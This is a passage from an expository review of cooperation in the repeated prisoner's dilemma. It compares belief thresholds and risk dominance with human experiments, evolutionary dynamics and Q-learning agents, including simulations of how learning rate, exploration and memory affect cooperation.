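If beliefs were fully correlated, group size would make no difference, but going from two players to four at $9 nearly ended cooperation. Assuming independent beliefs gives better predictions. Four players at $1 should then behave like two at $9, and after the first round their cooperation rates were close, at 41% and 45%. Ten players at $1 should also behave like four at $9, which is less accurate for individual choices (cooperation rates were 19% and 1%). In the last five matches, though, neither of these two treatments produced any successful cooperation, as no player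 ever saw all the others cooperate.

The independent version fails to predict first moves. Four players at $1 began by cooperating 79% of the time, compared with 50% for two players at $9, even though the threshold was the same. This is awkward for the theory because the threshold is meant to be a rule for the first move. People may be more willing to risk a mistake that costs little than the theory allows, and Boczoń and colleagues did find more people who cooperated unconditionally at $1. The later rate is easier to understand. If 79% of players start by cooperating, all four members of a group do so about 39% of the time, and most of the other groups stop cooperating.

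Boczoń and colleagues also changed the group size halfway through some sessions to see whether people would keep playing as they had before. First-round cooperation jumped from 18% to 60% as soon as groups of four became pairs. It fell only gradually when pairs became groups of four, reaching 17% by the last match. Past cooperation therefore delayed the effect of a higher threshold but didn't prevent it.

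In another treatment, only two of the four players had to cooperate for the group to succeed, which gave each player a reason to leave it to the others. At $9, this makes starting to cooperate a bad choice whatever a player believes the others will do, because cooperating is likely either to fail or to be unnecessary. As the theory predicts, these groups succeeded less often than ordinary pairs (26% of rounds compared with 36%). The theory does not explain why they did better than groups that needed all four players to cooperate, which never succeeded.

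### Talk, and a partner whose strategy is known

If people fail to cooperate because they doubt their partners, removing the doubt should restore cooperation. Boczoń and colleagues let groups of four chat freely before each match in the $9 game, where almost nobody had cooperated without chat. First-round cooperation rose to 99% and later cooperation to 81%. They then repeated this with δ = 0.5, the minimum discount factor, at which a player must be certain that the others will cooperate to be willing to do so. Chat raised first-round cooperation to 30%, but later cooperation was only 4%.

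Boczoń and colleagues conclude that the belief threshold applies to players who cannot talk. The Potsdam results suggest a milder conclusion, because chat increased cooperation at both values of S, but in the later matches people still cooperated less when S was 0. Andres also analysed the messages and found one cluster in which people discussed "risk" and "trust" alongside the option to defect. On this evidence, the threshold still matters for people who remain unsure after talking.

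Duffy, Hopkins and Kornienko (2021), in *Facing the Grim Truth*, removed doubt about the partner's strategy by having subjects play 24 matches against a computer that they knew would play grim trigger. The best policy was to cooperate throughout if δ was above 0.5 and defect throughout if it was below. First-round cooperation rose from 9.5% at δ = 0.1 to 76% at δ = 0.7, a much stronger response to δ than in experiments where people play each other. But about a quarter of first moves were still wrong at δ = 0.7, and 52% of subjects cooperated at least once after they had already defected, which could gain them nothing. Some of what looks like caution about a human partner may therefore be ordinary error.

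### When moves go wrong

Researchers disagree more about how well the measure predicts play when players make mistakes. In 2012, Drew Fudenberg, David Rand and Anna Dreber published an experiment in which the computer sometimes switched a player's move to its opposite. Players knew when this happened to their own move but not when it happened to their partner's. Cooperating cost a player c and gave the partner b, and δ was 0.875. The table shows the games in which the computer switched one move in eight, with thresholds calculated by Bigoni and colleagues.

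| | b/c = 1.5 | b/c = 2 | b/c = 2.5 | b/c = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belief threshold, tit-for-tat | over 100% | 52% | 35% | 17% |
| Belief threshold, Payback | 81% | 40% | 27% | 13% |
| First-round cooperation | 54% | 75% | 79% | 76% |
| Cooperation in all rounds | 32% | 49% | 61% | 59% |

In Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber's experiment with noisy games, cooperation rose most between b/c = 1.5 and 2, but tit-for-tat becomes risk-dominant only between 2 and 2.5. They concluded that risk dominance had at best limited predictive power in such games. Bigoni and colleagues replied that this test compared always defect with the wrong cooperative strategy. Their own Payback strategy, in which an offender makes amends, becomes risk-dominant between 1.5 and 2, the same range in which cooperation rose most.

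They also re-estimated which strategies people had used. When they included Payback among the candidates, its estimated share in the noisy games was 7% to 15%, and the share of tit-for-tat fell to zero in three of the five games. Some people plausibly used Payback, but it was hardly the standard way to cooperate. At b/c = 2, an estimated 46% of players used versions of grim trigger that tolerate a defection or two before punishing permanently.

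The disagreement depends heavily on the 50% cut-off, which tit-for-tat misses by two percentage points at b/c = 2. Its threshold falls by at least 48 points between b/c = 1.5 and 2, and by only 17 points in the next step. Tit-for-tat therefore also predicts the largest rise in cooperation in the right place, if we consider the size of the threshold and not just whether it is above or below 50%. This makes the noisy data weak evidence against the belief threshold and weak evidence that people have Payback in mind.

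### How experience produces the pattern

In both the Potsdam experiment and the 2011 experiment behind the running example, the game's parameters mattered more as people gained experience. Fudenberg and Karreskog Rehbinder built a six-parameter model that explains behavior mainly through learning and assumes that everyone follows the same rule.

1. **The first match.** A player cooperates in the first round with probability 1/(1+e^−x), where x = −0.27 + 1.29(δ−δ*) + experience. Experience starts at zero.
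2. **Later rounds of a match.** Behaviour depends only on the previous round and never changes. Players cooperate 99.5% of the time after mutual cooperation, 35.5% after a round in which only one of them cooperated and 1.2% after mutual defection. This is the "Semi-Grim" pattern that Breitmoser described.
3. **Learning between matches.** The player adds up the payoffs from the whole match, on a scale where mutual defection is worth 0 a round and mutual cooperation 1. If the player cooperated in the first round, experience rises by 0.18 times this total. If the player defected, it falls by the same amount.

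In the running example with R = 40 and δ = 0.75, the chance of cooperating in the first round of the first match is 48%. After one match of average length (four rounds), the chance of cooperating in the first round of the next match is as follows:

| What happened in the match | Total payoff | Chance of cooperating next time |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated throughout | 4 | 66% |
| Both defected throughout | 0 | 48% |
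| Player cooperated alone, then both defected | −0.87 | 44% |
| Player defected on a cooperator, then both defected | 1.67 | 41% |

Players in this model don't estimate how likely a partner is to cooperate or compare that likelihood with a threshold. The game's parameters have only a small direct effect on a player's first choice. The initial chance of cooperating is 43% when δ equals δ* and 53% when δ is 0.3 above δ*. By the last match, about 88% of the predicted variation between games comes from learning.

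Roughly half of the players begin by cooperating whatever the game, which is close to the 50-50 mix used to define risk dominance. This helps to explain why a cut-off of one half works. Against this mix, starting with cooperation tends to earn less than defecting when δ is below δ*, so players learn to defect. Consistent with this, people who defected in the first round earned more on average in all but one of the experimental sessions with δ below δ*. When δ was up to 0.15 above δ*, the two choices earned about the same and cooperation stayed near 50%. Cooperation grew over a session only when δ was higher still, which fits the 2011 finding that risk dominance is not enough to ensure it.

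Fudenberg and Karreskog Rehbinder tested the model on sessions they had not used to estimate it. Its typical error in predicting a session's average cooperation rate was about 12 percentage points, compared with 14 for a straight-line prediction from δ−δ* and 23 for guessing the same rate every time. The best machine-learning method did almost as well on familiar games but was worse at predicting new ones. Letting players also learn how to behave in later rounds did not improve the predictions.

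The model also implies that cooperation rates depend on more than δ−δ*. Two games can have the same δ and δ* but differ in how much of the risk comes from the temptation to defect and how much from the loss from cooperating alone. The "equal weights" axiom treats such games as equivalent, but the model predicts different cooperation rates for them. There are not yet enough experiments to test this prediction.

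Chance also matters, because a lucky run of long, cooperative early matches can affect all later play. Fudenberg and Karreskog Rehbinder simulated 1,000 groups of 14 players in each of the six games from the 2011 experiment, for 10,000 matches.

| Game | Belief threshold | Median simulated cooperation | Middle 90% of groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| R = 32, δ = 0.5 | not an equilibrium | 1% | 0–4% |
| R = 40, δ = 0.5 | 72% | 1% | 0–5% |
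| R = 48, δ = 0.5 | 38% | 40% | 0–79% |
| R = 32, δ = 0.75 | 81% | 6% | 0–38% |
| R = 40, δ = 0.75 | 27% | 51% | 18–83% |
| R = 48, δ = 0.75 | 16% | 80% | 54–100% |

At R = 48 and δ = 0.5, identical players following the same rules can end up with almost any cooperation rate between zero and nearly 80%. An experiment with only two or three sessions therefore provides little evidence of what people usually do in such a game.

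### People facing learning algorithms

Blonski, Eibelshäuser and colleagues (2024), in *Human and Algorithmic Cooperation*, studied how people cooperate with machines. They recruited 1,847 people online for a game with T = 120, R = 90, P = 40 and S = 0, which gives a minimum discount factor of 0.375 and a δ* of 0.583. One group played other people, and a second played an "imitator", which copied the choices of randomly drawn human players in similar situations. A third group played an "optimizer", a reinforcement learner that had trained against the imitator to maximise its own payoff. Participants knew which kind of partner they had. The table gives first-round cooperation after the first three of ten matches.

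| | δ = 0.4 | δ = 0.55 | δ = 0.85 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief threshold | 92% | 56% | 14% |
| People playing people | 41% | 53% | 77% |
| People playing the imitator | 26% | 30% | 65% |
| People playing the optimizer | 10% | 8% | 57% |
| The optimizer's own choices | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The imitator behaved like a person, but people cooperated less with it than with other people because they knew it was a machine. Their choices came closest to the pattern that δ* predicts when they played the optimizer, with little cooperation at the two lower values of δ and much more at the highest. Much of this pattern developed over several matches, as people discovered that the optimizer never started by cooperating when δ was low.

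Blonski and colleagues emphasise that the optimizer arrived at the δ* rule without knowing the theory, but the thresholds in the table suggest a simple explanation. In the three games, people cooperated 41%, 53% and 77% of the time, and the thresholds were 92%, 56% and 14%. A learner that simply finds the best reply to this population should therefore defect in the first two games and cooperate in the third, at least if its only options are grim trigger and always defect. In the second game (δ = 0.55), cooperation was three percentage points below the threshold, so if people had cooperated slightly more often, the learner might have learned to cooperate below δ*.

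The optimizer's training also worked poorly at δ = 0.85. It averaged 56 points a round, less than the imitator's 63, while its human partners averaged 87. It had learned to play against copies of people who thought they were playing other people, but its actual partners knew they were playing an algorithm.

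## From a player's beliefs to a learning process

A player can use the belief threshold to decide whether to start cooperating, but a learning agent makes no such calculation. Its eventual behavior depends on its initial settings, such as the values in its Q-table, and on how it updates them. The initial settings that lead to a given outcome, such as mutual defection, make up that outcome's learning basin.

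In one simple process, the boundary of the defecting basin is exactly the belief threshold, which is why economists also use "basin of attraction" for beliefs.

### Selection between two strategies

The process is replicator dynamics, a model of natural selection. Members of a large population meet in random pairs, and each uses a fixed strategy. A strategy's share of the population grows at a rate equal to its average payoff minus the population's average payoff.

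Suppose a share x of the population plays grim trigger and the rest always defect. In the running example with R = 40 and δ = 0.75, the average payoffs are

grim trigger: 160x + 87(1−x)

always defect: 125x + 100(1−x).

The difference is 35x − 13(1−x), or ux − v(1−x) in general, where u is the loss from abandoning cooperation and v the loss from cooperating alone. Grim trigger's advantage over the population average is (1−x) times this difference, because grim trigger itself makes up a share x of that average. Its share therefore changes at the rate

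dx/dt = x(1−x)[ux − v(1−x)].

Grim trigger's share of the population stays constant if it is 0, 1 or v/(u+v), which is 13/48, or about 27%. The 27% rest point is unstable. At a share of 30%, grim trigger earns 1.4 points more than always defect and spreads. At 25%, it earns 1 point less and dies out. A population that starts below 27% therefore ends in permanent defection, and this critical starting share is the same as the belief threshold.

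The two are equal because x is also the probability of meeting a grim-trigger partner. A player who knew x would therefore choose grim trigger exactly when it spreads.

A small change to the model can break this equality. Suppose two learners replace the population. Each has its own probability of using grim trigger, which changes according to how well grim trigger does against the other learner. If they start at 10% and 60%, they end up cooperating, although one began far below the threshold. If they start at 10% and 40%, they end up defecting. The basin of defection now covers between 18% and 19% of all possible starting pairs of probabilities, instead of 27%, even though the payoffs and the type of dynamics are the same.

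### Rare mistakes

In replicator dynamics, a population stays at whichever outcome it reaches, and which one it reaches depends on where it started. In *Stochastic Evolutionary Game Dynamics* (1990), Foster and Young asked which outcomes survive when random shocks never stop, and called these outcomes stochastically stable.

Two papers in the January 1993 issue of *Econometrica* applied this idea to people learning to play a game. *Learning, Mutation, and Long Run Equilibria in Games* (Kandori, Mailath and Rob, 1993) studies a finite population in which more successful strategies spread, but strategies can also change at random in any period. In *The Evolution of Conventions* (Young, 1993), players choose a best reply to incomplete information about past play and occasionally make mistakes. When mistakes are very rare, the players typically follow one equilibrium almost all the time.

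Counting the mistakes needed to leave each outcome identifies that equilibrium. Suppose 100 players choose between grim trigger and always defect, with a threshold of 27%. If everyone defects, about 27 players must switch to grim trigger by mistake in the same period before it becomes the best reply for the others, whereas about 73 must switch to always defect if everyone plays grim trigger. When each mistake is improbable, 73 at once are far less likely than 27, so the population spends almost all its time cooperating.

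This justifies the 50% cut-off without relying on anyone's beliefs. Cooperation is harder to leave than defection if the threshold is below one half, which is also the condition for cooperation to be risk-dominant. However, the long run may take a very long time to arrive. If each player makes a mistake 1% of the time, 27 or more mistakes coincide about once in 10³⁰ periods.

The argument also depends on having a population of players who choose best replies, and on mistakes being rare, independent and equally likely in both directions. With only two players, a single mistake can be enough to move play away from either outcome, so counting mistakes does not distinguish between them. Learning agents also tend to change gradually and explore one move at a time, whereas a mistake in this model means playing the wrong strategy for a whole match.

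The stable outcome also depends on the assumed mistake rates. Bergin and Lipman showed in 1996 that any outcome that persists without mistakes can become the stable one under suitable mistake rates. If players make mistakes with probability ε when everyone cooperates but only ε³ when everyone defects, the probability of leaving defection is of order ε⁸¹, compared with ε⁷³ for leaving cooperation, so defection becomes the stable outcome.

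### What happens with more strategies

The count of 27 against 73 applies to a population that can use only grim trigger or always defect. *In defense of DEFECT* (Volij, 2001) allows many more strategies by letting players choose finite automata, which are simple machines with a fixed number of internal states, each specifying a move. Always defect needs one state, and grim trigger and tit-for-tat need two.

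Volij's players prefer the machine with the higher average payoff over an infinite game and, if two machines earn the same, the one with fewer states. In each period, every player sees what a sample of the others chose in the previous period and picks a best reply. Volij proved that if the number of states is limited, the population ends up always defecting, wherever it starts.

Suppose everyone plays grim trigger. A machine that cooperates unconditionally earns just as much against grim trigger and needs only one state, so players switch to it. The best reply to unconditional cooperation is to always defect, and once everyone does that, nobody has a reason to change. More elaborate machines only delay this, because players can eventually drift to a best reply that ignores the partner's moves and so doesn't punish defection.

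This does not require mistakes, so Bergin and Lipman's objection does not apply. Volij's players are also perfectly patient, which lowers the two-strategy belief threshold to zero. The comparison between grim trigger and always defect therefore favours cooperation as strongly as it can, yet Volij's population always defects.

Binmore and Samuelson (1991), in *Evolutionary Stability in Repeated Games Played by Finite Automata*, had reached nearly the opposite conclusion, that only "utilitarian" outcomes survive, which here means mutual cooperation. Both analyses use finite automata and favor simpler machines, and Volij attributes the disagreement to how each weighs simplicity.

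Suppose almost everyone uses one machine, and a few players try a simpler one that earns the same against the common machine but does badly against itself. Binmore and Samuelson compare average payoffs first and consider simplicity only in a tie. The simpler machine's average is slightly lower, so it cannot spread. Volij uses the standard definition of evolutionary stability, under which the simpler machine can spread, because it gains from its simplicity in almost every match and loses payoff only in the rare matches against itself.

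Replicator dynamics with more than two strategies is just as sensitive to the details of the model. Schlag (1993), in *Dynamic Stability in the Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma Played by Finite Automata*, gave players a discount factor and a cost for every state of their automaton. Always defect was then the only single strategy to which a population returns after any small disturbance. Dal Bó and Pujals (2012), in *The Evolutionary Robustness of Forgiveness and Cooperation*, left out this cost and had patient players make occasional errors. Some forgiving strategies can then repel an invasion of a given size by any finite set of alternatives, but always defect and grim trigger cannot.

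The size of the defecting basin can also depend on how long strategies are. In a variant with restarts, *Convergence of Replicator Dynamics in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with Restarts* (2026) shows that the basin shrinks towards zero as players become patient and the sequences of moves they can use get longer. According to *No Strategy Can Win in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, if there is no limit on strategies, some sequence of new strategies can destabilise any equilibrium, so populations keep moving between equilibria with different levels of cooperation.

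### From Q-learning to replicator dynamics

These models describe populations, but they are mathematically linked to individual learning agents. Karl Tuyls, Katja Verbeeck and Tom Lenaerts first derived the link in 2003 for Q-learners that explore by softmax choice. Such a learner chooses each action with probability proportional to e^(Q/τ), where Q is the action's estimated value and τ is the "temperature". At a temperature near zero it almost always picks the action with the highest estimated value, and at a very high temperature it chooses nearly at random.

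*Dynamics of Boltzmann Q-Learning in Two-Player Two-Action Games* (Kianercy and Galstyan, 2011) gives a derivation for learners that do not condition on previous rounds. In the derivation below, a learner chooses between actions A and B, and x is the probability of choosing A.

1. The softmax rule implies that ln[x/(1−x)] = (Q_A − Q_B)/τ.
2. Each Q-value moves towards its action's current average payoff at a rate given by the learning rate α. The difference Q_A − Q_B therefore changes at the rate α[(payoff of A − payoff of B) − (Q_A − Q_B)].
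3. Combining the two steps gives

dx/dt = (α/τ) x(1−x)[(payoff of A − payoff of B) − τ ln(x/(1−x))].

Without the last term, this is replicator dynamics at a different speed. The last term represents exploration and pulls the learner towards choosing both actions equally often.

Kianercy and Galstyan found that in games with two stable equilibria, exploration above a critical temperature leaves only one resting point, which the learners reach from any start. The table shows their equations applied to two learners that choose between grim trigger and always defect for a whole match, at R = 40 and δ = 0.75. Both start with the same probability of choosing grim trigger.

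| Temperature τ, in payoff points | Starting probability above which they end up cooperating |
|---|---|
| Near 0 | 27% |
| 1 | 25% |
| 2 | 22% |
| 3 | 17% |
| Above 3.75 | Any |

A temperature of 3.75 is low enough that a learner whose partner always defected would choose grim trigger only about 3% of the time. But when both learners occasionally choose grim trigger, each makes it slightly more attractive to the other, and they gradually move to cooperation. If the belief threshold is above one half, exploration instead eliminates the cooperative outcome. Exploration therefore favours the risk-dominant equilibrium here, much as rare mistakes do in the population models.

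Garrido-Merchán states the link under the conditions that the temperature is constant and that Q-learning adjusts for how often the agent takes each action. Ordinary Q-learning makes no such adjustment, so its estimates for rare actions lag behind. Many prisoner's dilemma studies also use agents that explore with a fixed probability ε, however bad the alternative looks.

The most serious limit is that these learners don't remember the last round, so they can choose grim trigger only if the whole strategy is one of their available actions. A Q-learner with one round of memory has to learn grim trigger through separate choices in the states CC, CD, DC and DD, and may learn a different strategy instead.

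*Soft Decentralized Expected SARSA* (2026) calculates a learning basin for agents that do respond to earlier play. They move towards best replies with some inertia, and each can start with any of four strategies, which gives sixteen starting pairs. Within a certain range of discount factors, between 1/16 and 3/4 of the starting points lead to mutual grim trigger. For some payoffs, very patient agents that explore little have a larger cooperative basin if they update their estimates gradually than if they replace them completely each time. The belief threshold cannot capture this because it depends on the game, not on the learning rate.

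### An energy ratio for Q-learners

In *On the Emergence of Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Schaefer (2023) looked for a formula that depends on both the game and the learning rule. The paper starts with replicator dynamics for the strategies grim trigger and always defect, even though its agents are Q-learners with one round of memory and a fixed exploration probability.

Schaefer represents the dynamics as a landscape, using a potential function from physics. Its slope at each share x is the replicator rate of change with the sign reversed, so a ball rolling downhill moves in the same direction as the population. The hilltop is at the belief threshold, and the two sides lead down to permanent defection and permanent cooperation. The height of each drop is the "kinetic energy" that pulls the population towards that outcome.

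If p is the belief threshold, the ratio of the drop towards cooperation to the drop towards defection is

(1−p)³(1+p) / [p³(2−p)].

The ratio is 1 when p is one half and about 14.3 when p is 27%. Schaefer argues that it contains more information than the belief threshold, but it depends on nothing except p. For any threshold strictly between 0 and 1, it ranks games in the same order. What is new is the critical value with which Schaefer compares it:

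δ/(1−δ) × K(α) × ε.

Cooperation starts to emerge when the energy ratio reaches this value. The first term is the expected number of rounds after the current one, which is 3 at δ = 0.75. ε is the exploration probability, and K(α) is a correction that Schaefer estimated from the simulations separately for each learning rate α. K(α) rises from about 31 at α = 0.01 to about 1,400 at α = 0.1. Agents that learn faster or explore more therefore need a safer game before they cooperate.

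Converting the critical value back into a belief threshold shows how much this matters. At δ = 0.75, the formula predicts cooperation only in games with thresholds below these:

| | ε = 0.01 | ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| α = 0.01 | 51% | 30% |
| α = 0.1 | 20% | 10% |

The usual cut-off of one half is close to the first of these figures and far from the other three. At R = 48, where the belief threshold is 16%, the formula predicts cooperation for every combination in the table except fast learning with frequent exploration.

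Schaefer tested 150,000 combinations of payoffs, discount factors (δ), learning rates (α) and exploration probabilities (ε), simulating 100 games of a million rounds for each. Both α and ε ranged from 0.01 to 0.1, and δ from 0.525 to 0.975. With T = 50 and P = 25, the simulated values of R would run from about 38 to 49, so the game with R = 32 is outside that range.

The boundary between cooperation and defection was sharp in games that satisfied grim trigger's equilibrium condition by at least half the largest possible margin. The game with R = 48 and δ = 0.75 has a margin this large, but the one with R = 40 does not. In games with smaller margins, cooperation increased more gradually, and slow learners sometimes cooperated well before the formula predicted. Starting the agents with pessimistic Q-values reduced cooperation but left the boundary in about the same place.

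Schaefer counts a pair of strategies as cooperative only if it returns to cooperation after mutual defection and neither player receives S more than half the time. This excludes pairs of grim-trigger players, and Schaefer found no equally clear pattern when including them. The cooperative pairs mostly used always cooperate, win-stay-lose-shift or win-shift-lose-shift. A calculation based on grim trigger therefore predicts when agents will learn other strategies, including win-stay-lose-shift, whose own belief threshold is much higher. Schaefer presents the formula as an empirical regularity and offers no theorem to explain it.

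Schaefer also compared the algorithms with people, using 24 games from Dal Bó and Fréchette's survey and first moves in the seventh match. The correlation between human and algorithmic cooperation rates was above 0.8 in that match and in later ones. This is good evidence that similar changes in a game encourage both to cooperate, but weaker evidence that both start cooperating at the same point, because Schaefer had to decide how to treat exploration in people. The formula doesn't work when ε is zero, so Schaefer set K(α) × ε to 1 for people. The cut-off for the belief threshold is then 50% at δ = 0.5, 40% at δ = 0.75 and 31% at δ = 0.9.

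Schaefer's rule and the fixed 50% cut-off disagree in only one of the 24 games. That game has a δ of 0.875 and a belief threshold of 35%, just above the 33% that Schaefer's rule allows. Fewer than half of its 20 players cooperated, as Schaefer's rule predicts. But a curve with no δ/(1−δ) term, which Boczoń and colleagues fitted to data from the same survey, also puts cooperation slightly below half at a threshold of 35%.

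## Whether learning agents settle into cooperation

The payoffs in the running example come from an experiment with people, so researchers can train Q-learners on the same payoffs and compare them directly with the human players. Kasberger and colleagues made this comparison on a large scale in June 2026.

### Twelve games, a thousand pairs in each

The experiments cover twelve games, one for each combination of three values of R (32, 40 and 48) and four discount factors (0.5, 0.75, 0.9 and 0.95). In each game, 1,000 pairs of Q-learners were trained. The baseline agents remember one round and have a learning rate of 0.15.

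An agent starts by moving at random. The probability of a random move in round t is e^(−βt), where β is 0.000521 in the baseline, so it halves about every 1,330 rounds and drops below 1% after about 8,800. An agent makes only about 1,900 random moves in all of training. Kasberger and colleagues measure exploration by ν, the number of times an agent would try a given action in a given state by chance alone. In the baseline, ν is 20.

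After training, the pair plays 1,000 more rounds without learning or exploring. The cooperation rate is calculated from these rounds alone, so it excludes what the agents did while learning.

The paper takes its human data from earlier experiments where they exist. Nobody had yet studied people at R = 40 or 48 with a discount factor of 0.9 or more, so Kasberger and colleagues recruited 240 participants in Düsseldorf and Potsdam. Each played up to 15 matches, with a partner drawn at random from a group of ten for each match.

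### The order is right but the level is not

The table lists the twelve games from riskiest to safest. The thresholds are within a tenth of a percentage point of those in the paper.

| Game | Belief threshold | Cooperation, Q-learners | Cooperation, people |
|---|---|---|---|
| R = 32, δ = 0.5 | not an equilibrium | 0% | 8% |
| R = 32, δ = 0.75 | 81.3% | 0% | 19% |
| R = 40, δ = 0.5 | 72.2% | 0% | 21% |
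| R = 48, δ = 0.5 | 38.2% | 2.8% | 45% |
| R = 40, δ = 0.75 | 27.1% | 0.35% | 60% |
| R = 32, δ = 0.9 | 22.4% | 9% | 36% |
| R = 48, δ = 0.75 | 16.3% | 31% | 68% |
| R = 32, δ = 0.95 | 10.2% | 38% | 52% |
| R = 40, δ = 0.9 | 9.4% | 39% | 80% |
| R = 48, δ = 0.9 | 6.0% | 66% | 89% |
| R = 40, δ = 0.95 | 4.5% | 55% | 83% |
| R = 48, δ = 0.95 | 2.9% | 60% | 88% |

The threshold predicts the ranking of games by cooperation rate very well. Its rank correlation with the cooperation rate is −0.96 for the Q-learners and −0.93 for people, whose behavior it was meant to explain. The Q-learners never cooperate in the three games where cooperation does not risk-dominate always defect.

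Risk dominance poorly predicts how much the Q-learners cooperate. Cooperation is risk-dominant in the other nine games, but the Q-learners cooperate more than half the time in only three of them, while people do so in seven. The starkest case is R = 40 and δ = 0.75. A player there needs to be only 27% sure of a cooperative partner for cooperation to be the better choice, and people cooperate about 60% of the time, but the Q-learners almost never do. Their average cooperation rate of 0.35%, and the spread around it, match what would happen if three pairs out of 1,000 always cooperated, one pair cooperated every other round and the other 996 always defected.

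Excluding the games with R = 32, humans cooperate more than half the time once the threshold falls to around a third. Q-learners do so only once it falls to between 9% and 6%. A cut-off of one half is therefore far too high for Q-learners, although it correctly identifies the games in which they have no chance of cooperating.

The two columns measure slightly different things, because the human rates average over all matches, including the early ones in which people were still learning. In the four new games, people cooperated on 68% to 73% of moves in the first match and 86% to 99% in the last, so leaving out the early matches would widen the gap in these games. However, people arrive with a lifetime of experience cooperating and can guess at a partner's intentions, whereas a Q-learner starts with an arbitrary table.

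Pairs of agents playing the same game can also end up with very different cooperation rates, which an average doesn't show. At R = 40 and δ = 0.9, the standard deviation across pairs is 45 percentage points, close to the largest possible for an average of 39%. Most pairs must therefore cooperate nearly always or hardly ever, even though they have the same belief threshold and differ only in their random moves and small random variations in their starting tables.

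### Cooperation without grim trigger

The belief threshold compares always defect with grim trigger, but the baseline agents did not learn to cooperate through grim trigger in any of the twelve games. The table shows the strategies they learned in the four games where both sides are patient and R is at least 40.

| Share of agents | R = 40, δ = 0.9 | R = 48, δ = 0.9 | R = 40, δ = 0.95 | R = 48, δ = 0.95 |
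|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always defect | 43% | 3% | 23% | 3% |
| Win-stay-lose-shift | 18% | 15% | 18% | 10% |
| Win-shift-lose-shift | 7% | 56% | 9% | 64% |
| Tit-for-tat | 7% | 8% | 19% | 6% |
| Always cooperate | 6% | 11% | 13% | 7% |
| Grim trigger | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Other | 18% | 7% | 18% | 10% |

In the same four games, grim trigger, tit-for-tat and their close variants made up 83% to 95% of people's estimated strategies. People did not use win-shift-lose-shift.

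In *Q-Learning to Cooperate*, an early study of Q-learners, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2018) also found that the agents almost never settle on grim trigger. Their explanation is that a single random defection traps two grim-trigger agents in mutual defection until enough further exploration frees them, so agents that experience this repeatedly while training learn to avoid the strategy.

At R = 48, raising δ from 0.9 to 0.95 makes cooperation less risky, yet the Q-learners' cooperation rate falls from 66% to 60%. This happens because more of them learn win-shift-lose-shift at the higher δ, and two agents that use it cooperate only every other round. Kasberger and colleagues point to a similar fall among people, but it is probably noise, since it is one percentage point and comes from six groups per game whose averages varied by far more than that.

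### More exploration sharpens the boundary

The baseline agents may miss the chance to cooperate because they explore for only a short time. Kasberger and colleagues tested this in two ways. In one version, exploration fades fifty times more slowly (ν = 1,000), and each agent makes about 96,000 random moves. In the other, the probability of a random move never falls below 5% during training. The table shows seven of the nine games in which cooperation is risk-dominant.

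| Game | Belief threshold | Baseline | ν = 1,000 | At least 5% random moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R = 40, δ = 0.75 | 27% | 0.35% | 0% | 0% |
| R = 48, δ = 0.75 | 16% | 31% | 27% | 16% |
| R = 32, δ = 0.95 | 10% | 38% | 8% | 0.4% |
| R = 40, δ = 0.9 | 9% | 39% | 20% | 3% |
| R = 48, δ = 0.9 | 6% | 66% | 81% | 84% |
| R = 40, δ = 0.95 | 5% | 55% | 85% | 74% |
| R = 48, δ = 0.95 | 3% | 60% | 91% | 92% |

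More exploration raises cooperation in the three safest games and lowers it in the others. With ν = 1,000, the Q-learners cooperate a little more than people do at δ = 0.95 and R = 40 or 48. But the threshold between cooperation and defection stays somewhere between 6% and 9%, and it becomes sharper.

In the game with R = 32 and δ = 0.95, exploration almost eliminates cooperation, even though cooperation is risk-dominant by a wide margin. This differs from simpler models of learning, in which agents choose between grim trigger and always defect for a whole match and exploration tends to favour whichever is risk-dominant. The result fits better with Schaefer's finding that Q-learners need a safer game to cooperate if they explore more.

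The strategies that agents learn explain part of the pattern. As exploration increases, win-stay-lose-shift becomes the most common strategy in the four games with patient players and R of at least 40. At R = 32, win-stay-lose-shift punishes defection too weakly to deter it, so agents that explore a lot have little reason to keep using it. When R = 32 and δ = 0.95, 92% of these agents learn to always defect.

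Calculating the threshold for win-stay-lose-shift instead of grim trigger does not repair the measure. At R = 40, this threshold falls only from 79% to 75% when δ rises from 0.9 to 0.95, and it stays far above one half. But the cooperation rate of the agents with ν = 1,000 rises from 20% to 85%.

### Learning rate, memory and starting values

The belief threshold is a property of the game, but different agents can produce very different results in the same game. At R = 40 and δ = 0.9, cooperation is about 39% with the baseline learning rate of 0.15, around 20% with a rate of 0.25, and around 16% with a rate of 0.05.

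Agents with a longer memory can learn more elaborate strategies. An agent that remembers two rounds distinguishes 16 states, and one that remembers three distinguishes 64. Kasberger and colleagues let exploration fade more slowly for these agents, so that they would visit each entry of their larger table by chance as often as agents with a shorter memory do.

| Cooperation rate | One round | Two rounds | Three rounds |
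|---|---|---|---|
| R = 48, δ = 0.95, ν = 20 | 60% | 49% | 46% |
| R = 48, δ = 0.95, ν = 1,000 | 91% | 100% | 100% |
| R = 48, δ = 0.75, ν = 20 | 31% | 23% | 22% |
| R = 48, δ = 0.75, ν = 1,000 | 27% | 3% | 0% |

With little exploration, a longer memory reduces cooperation somewhat in both games. With a lot of exploration, it leads agents to cooperate almost always in the safer game and almost never in the riskier one. Calvano and colleagues had found that remembering two rounds helped cooperation, as would be expected in a sufficiently safe game with enough exploration.

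Kasberger and colleagues tested Q-learners with 75 combinations of learning rate, exploration and memory. With every combination, people cooperated more than the Q-learners on average over the twelve games, by between 20 and 50 percentage points.

Starting values have a limited effect on cooperation. The baseline table begins with entries of about 6/(1−δ), half of what an agent would get if its partner exploited it forever. Kasberger and colleagues also tried five other starting points, up to 50/(1−δ), the amount an agent would get by exploiting its partner forever. At R = 40 and δ = 0.75, cooperation stayed between 0.25% and 0.5% in every case. The agents' failure to cooperate in this game is therefore not due to a poor starting point, at least not one that a uniform change in the initial table would correct. In the safest game (R = 48, δ = 0.95), optimistic starting values raised cooperation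 from 60% to 75%.

*Self-Play Q-Learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Bertrand, Duque and colleagues, 2023) proves that under broad conditions, Q-learners that train against each other learn win-stay-lose-shift rather than always-defect. Kasberger and colleagues point out that the proof depends on the Q-table's initial values. Their own agents begin with thousands of mostly random rounds, which probably erase much of the initial table. The proof does not contradict their simulations, because it shows that Q-learners can reach cooperation from suitable conditions, while the simulations measure how often a particular training schedule gets them there.

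### When partners change

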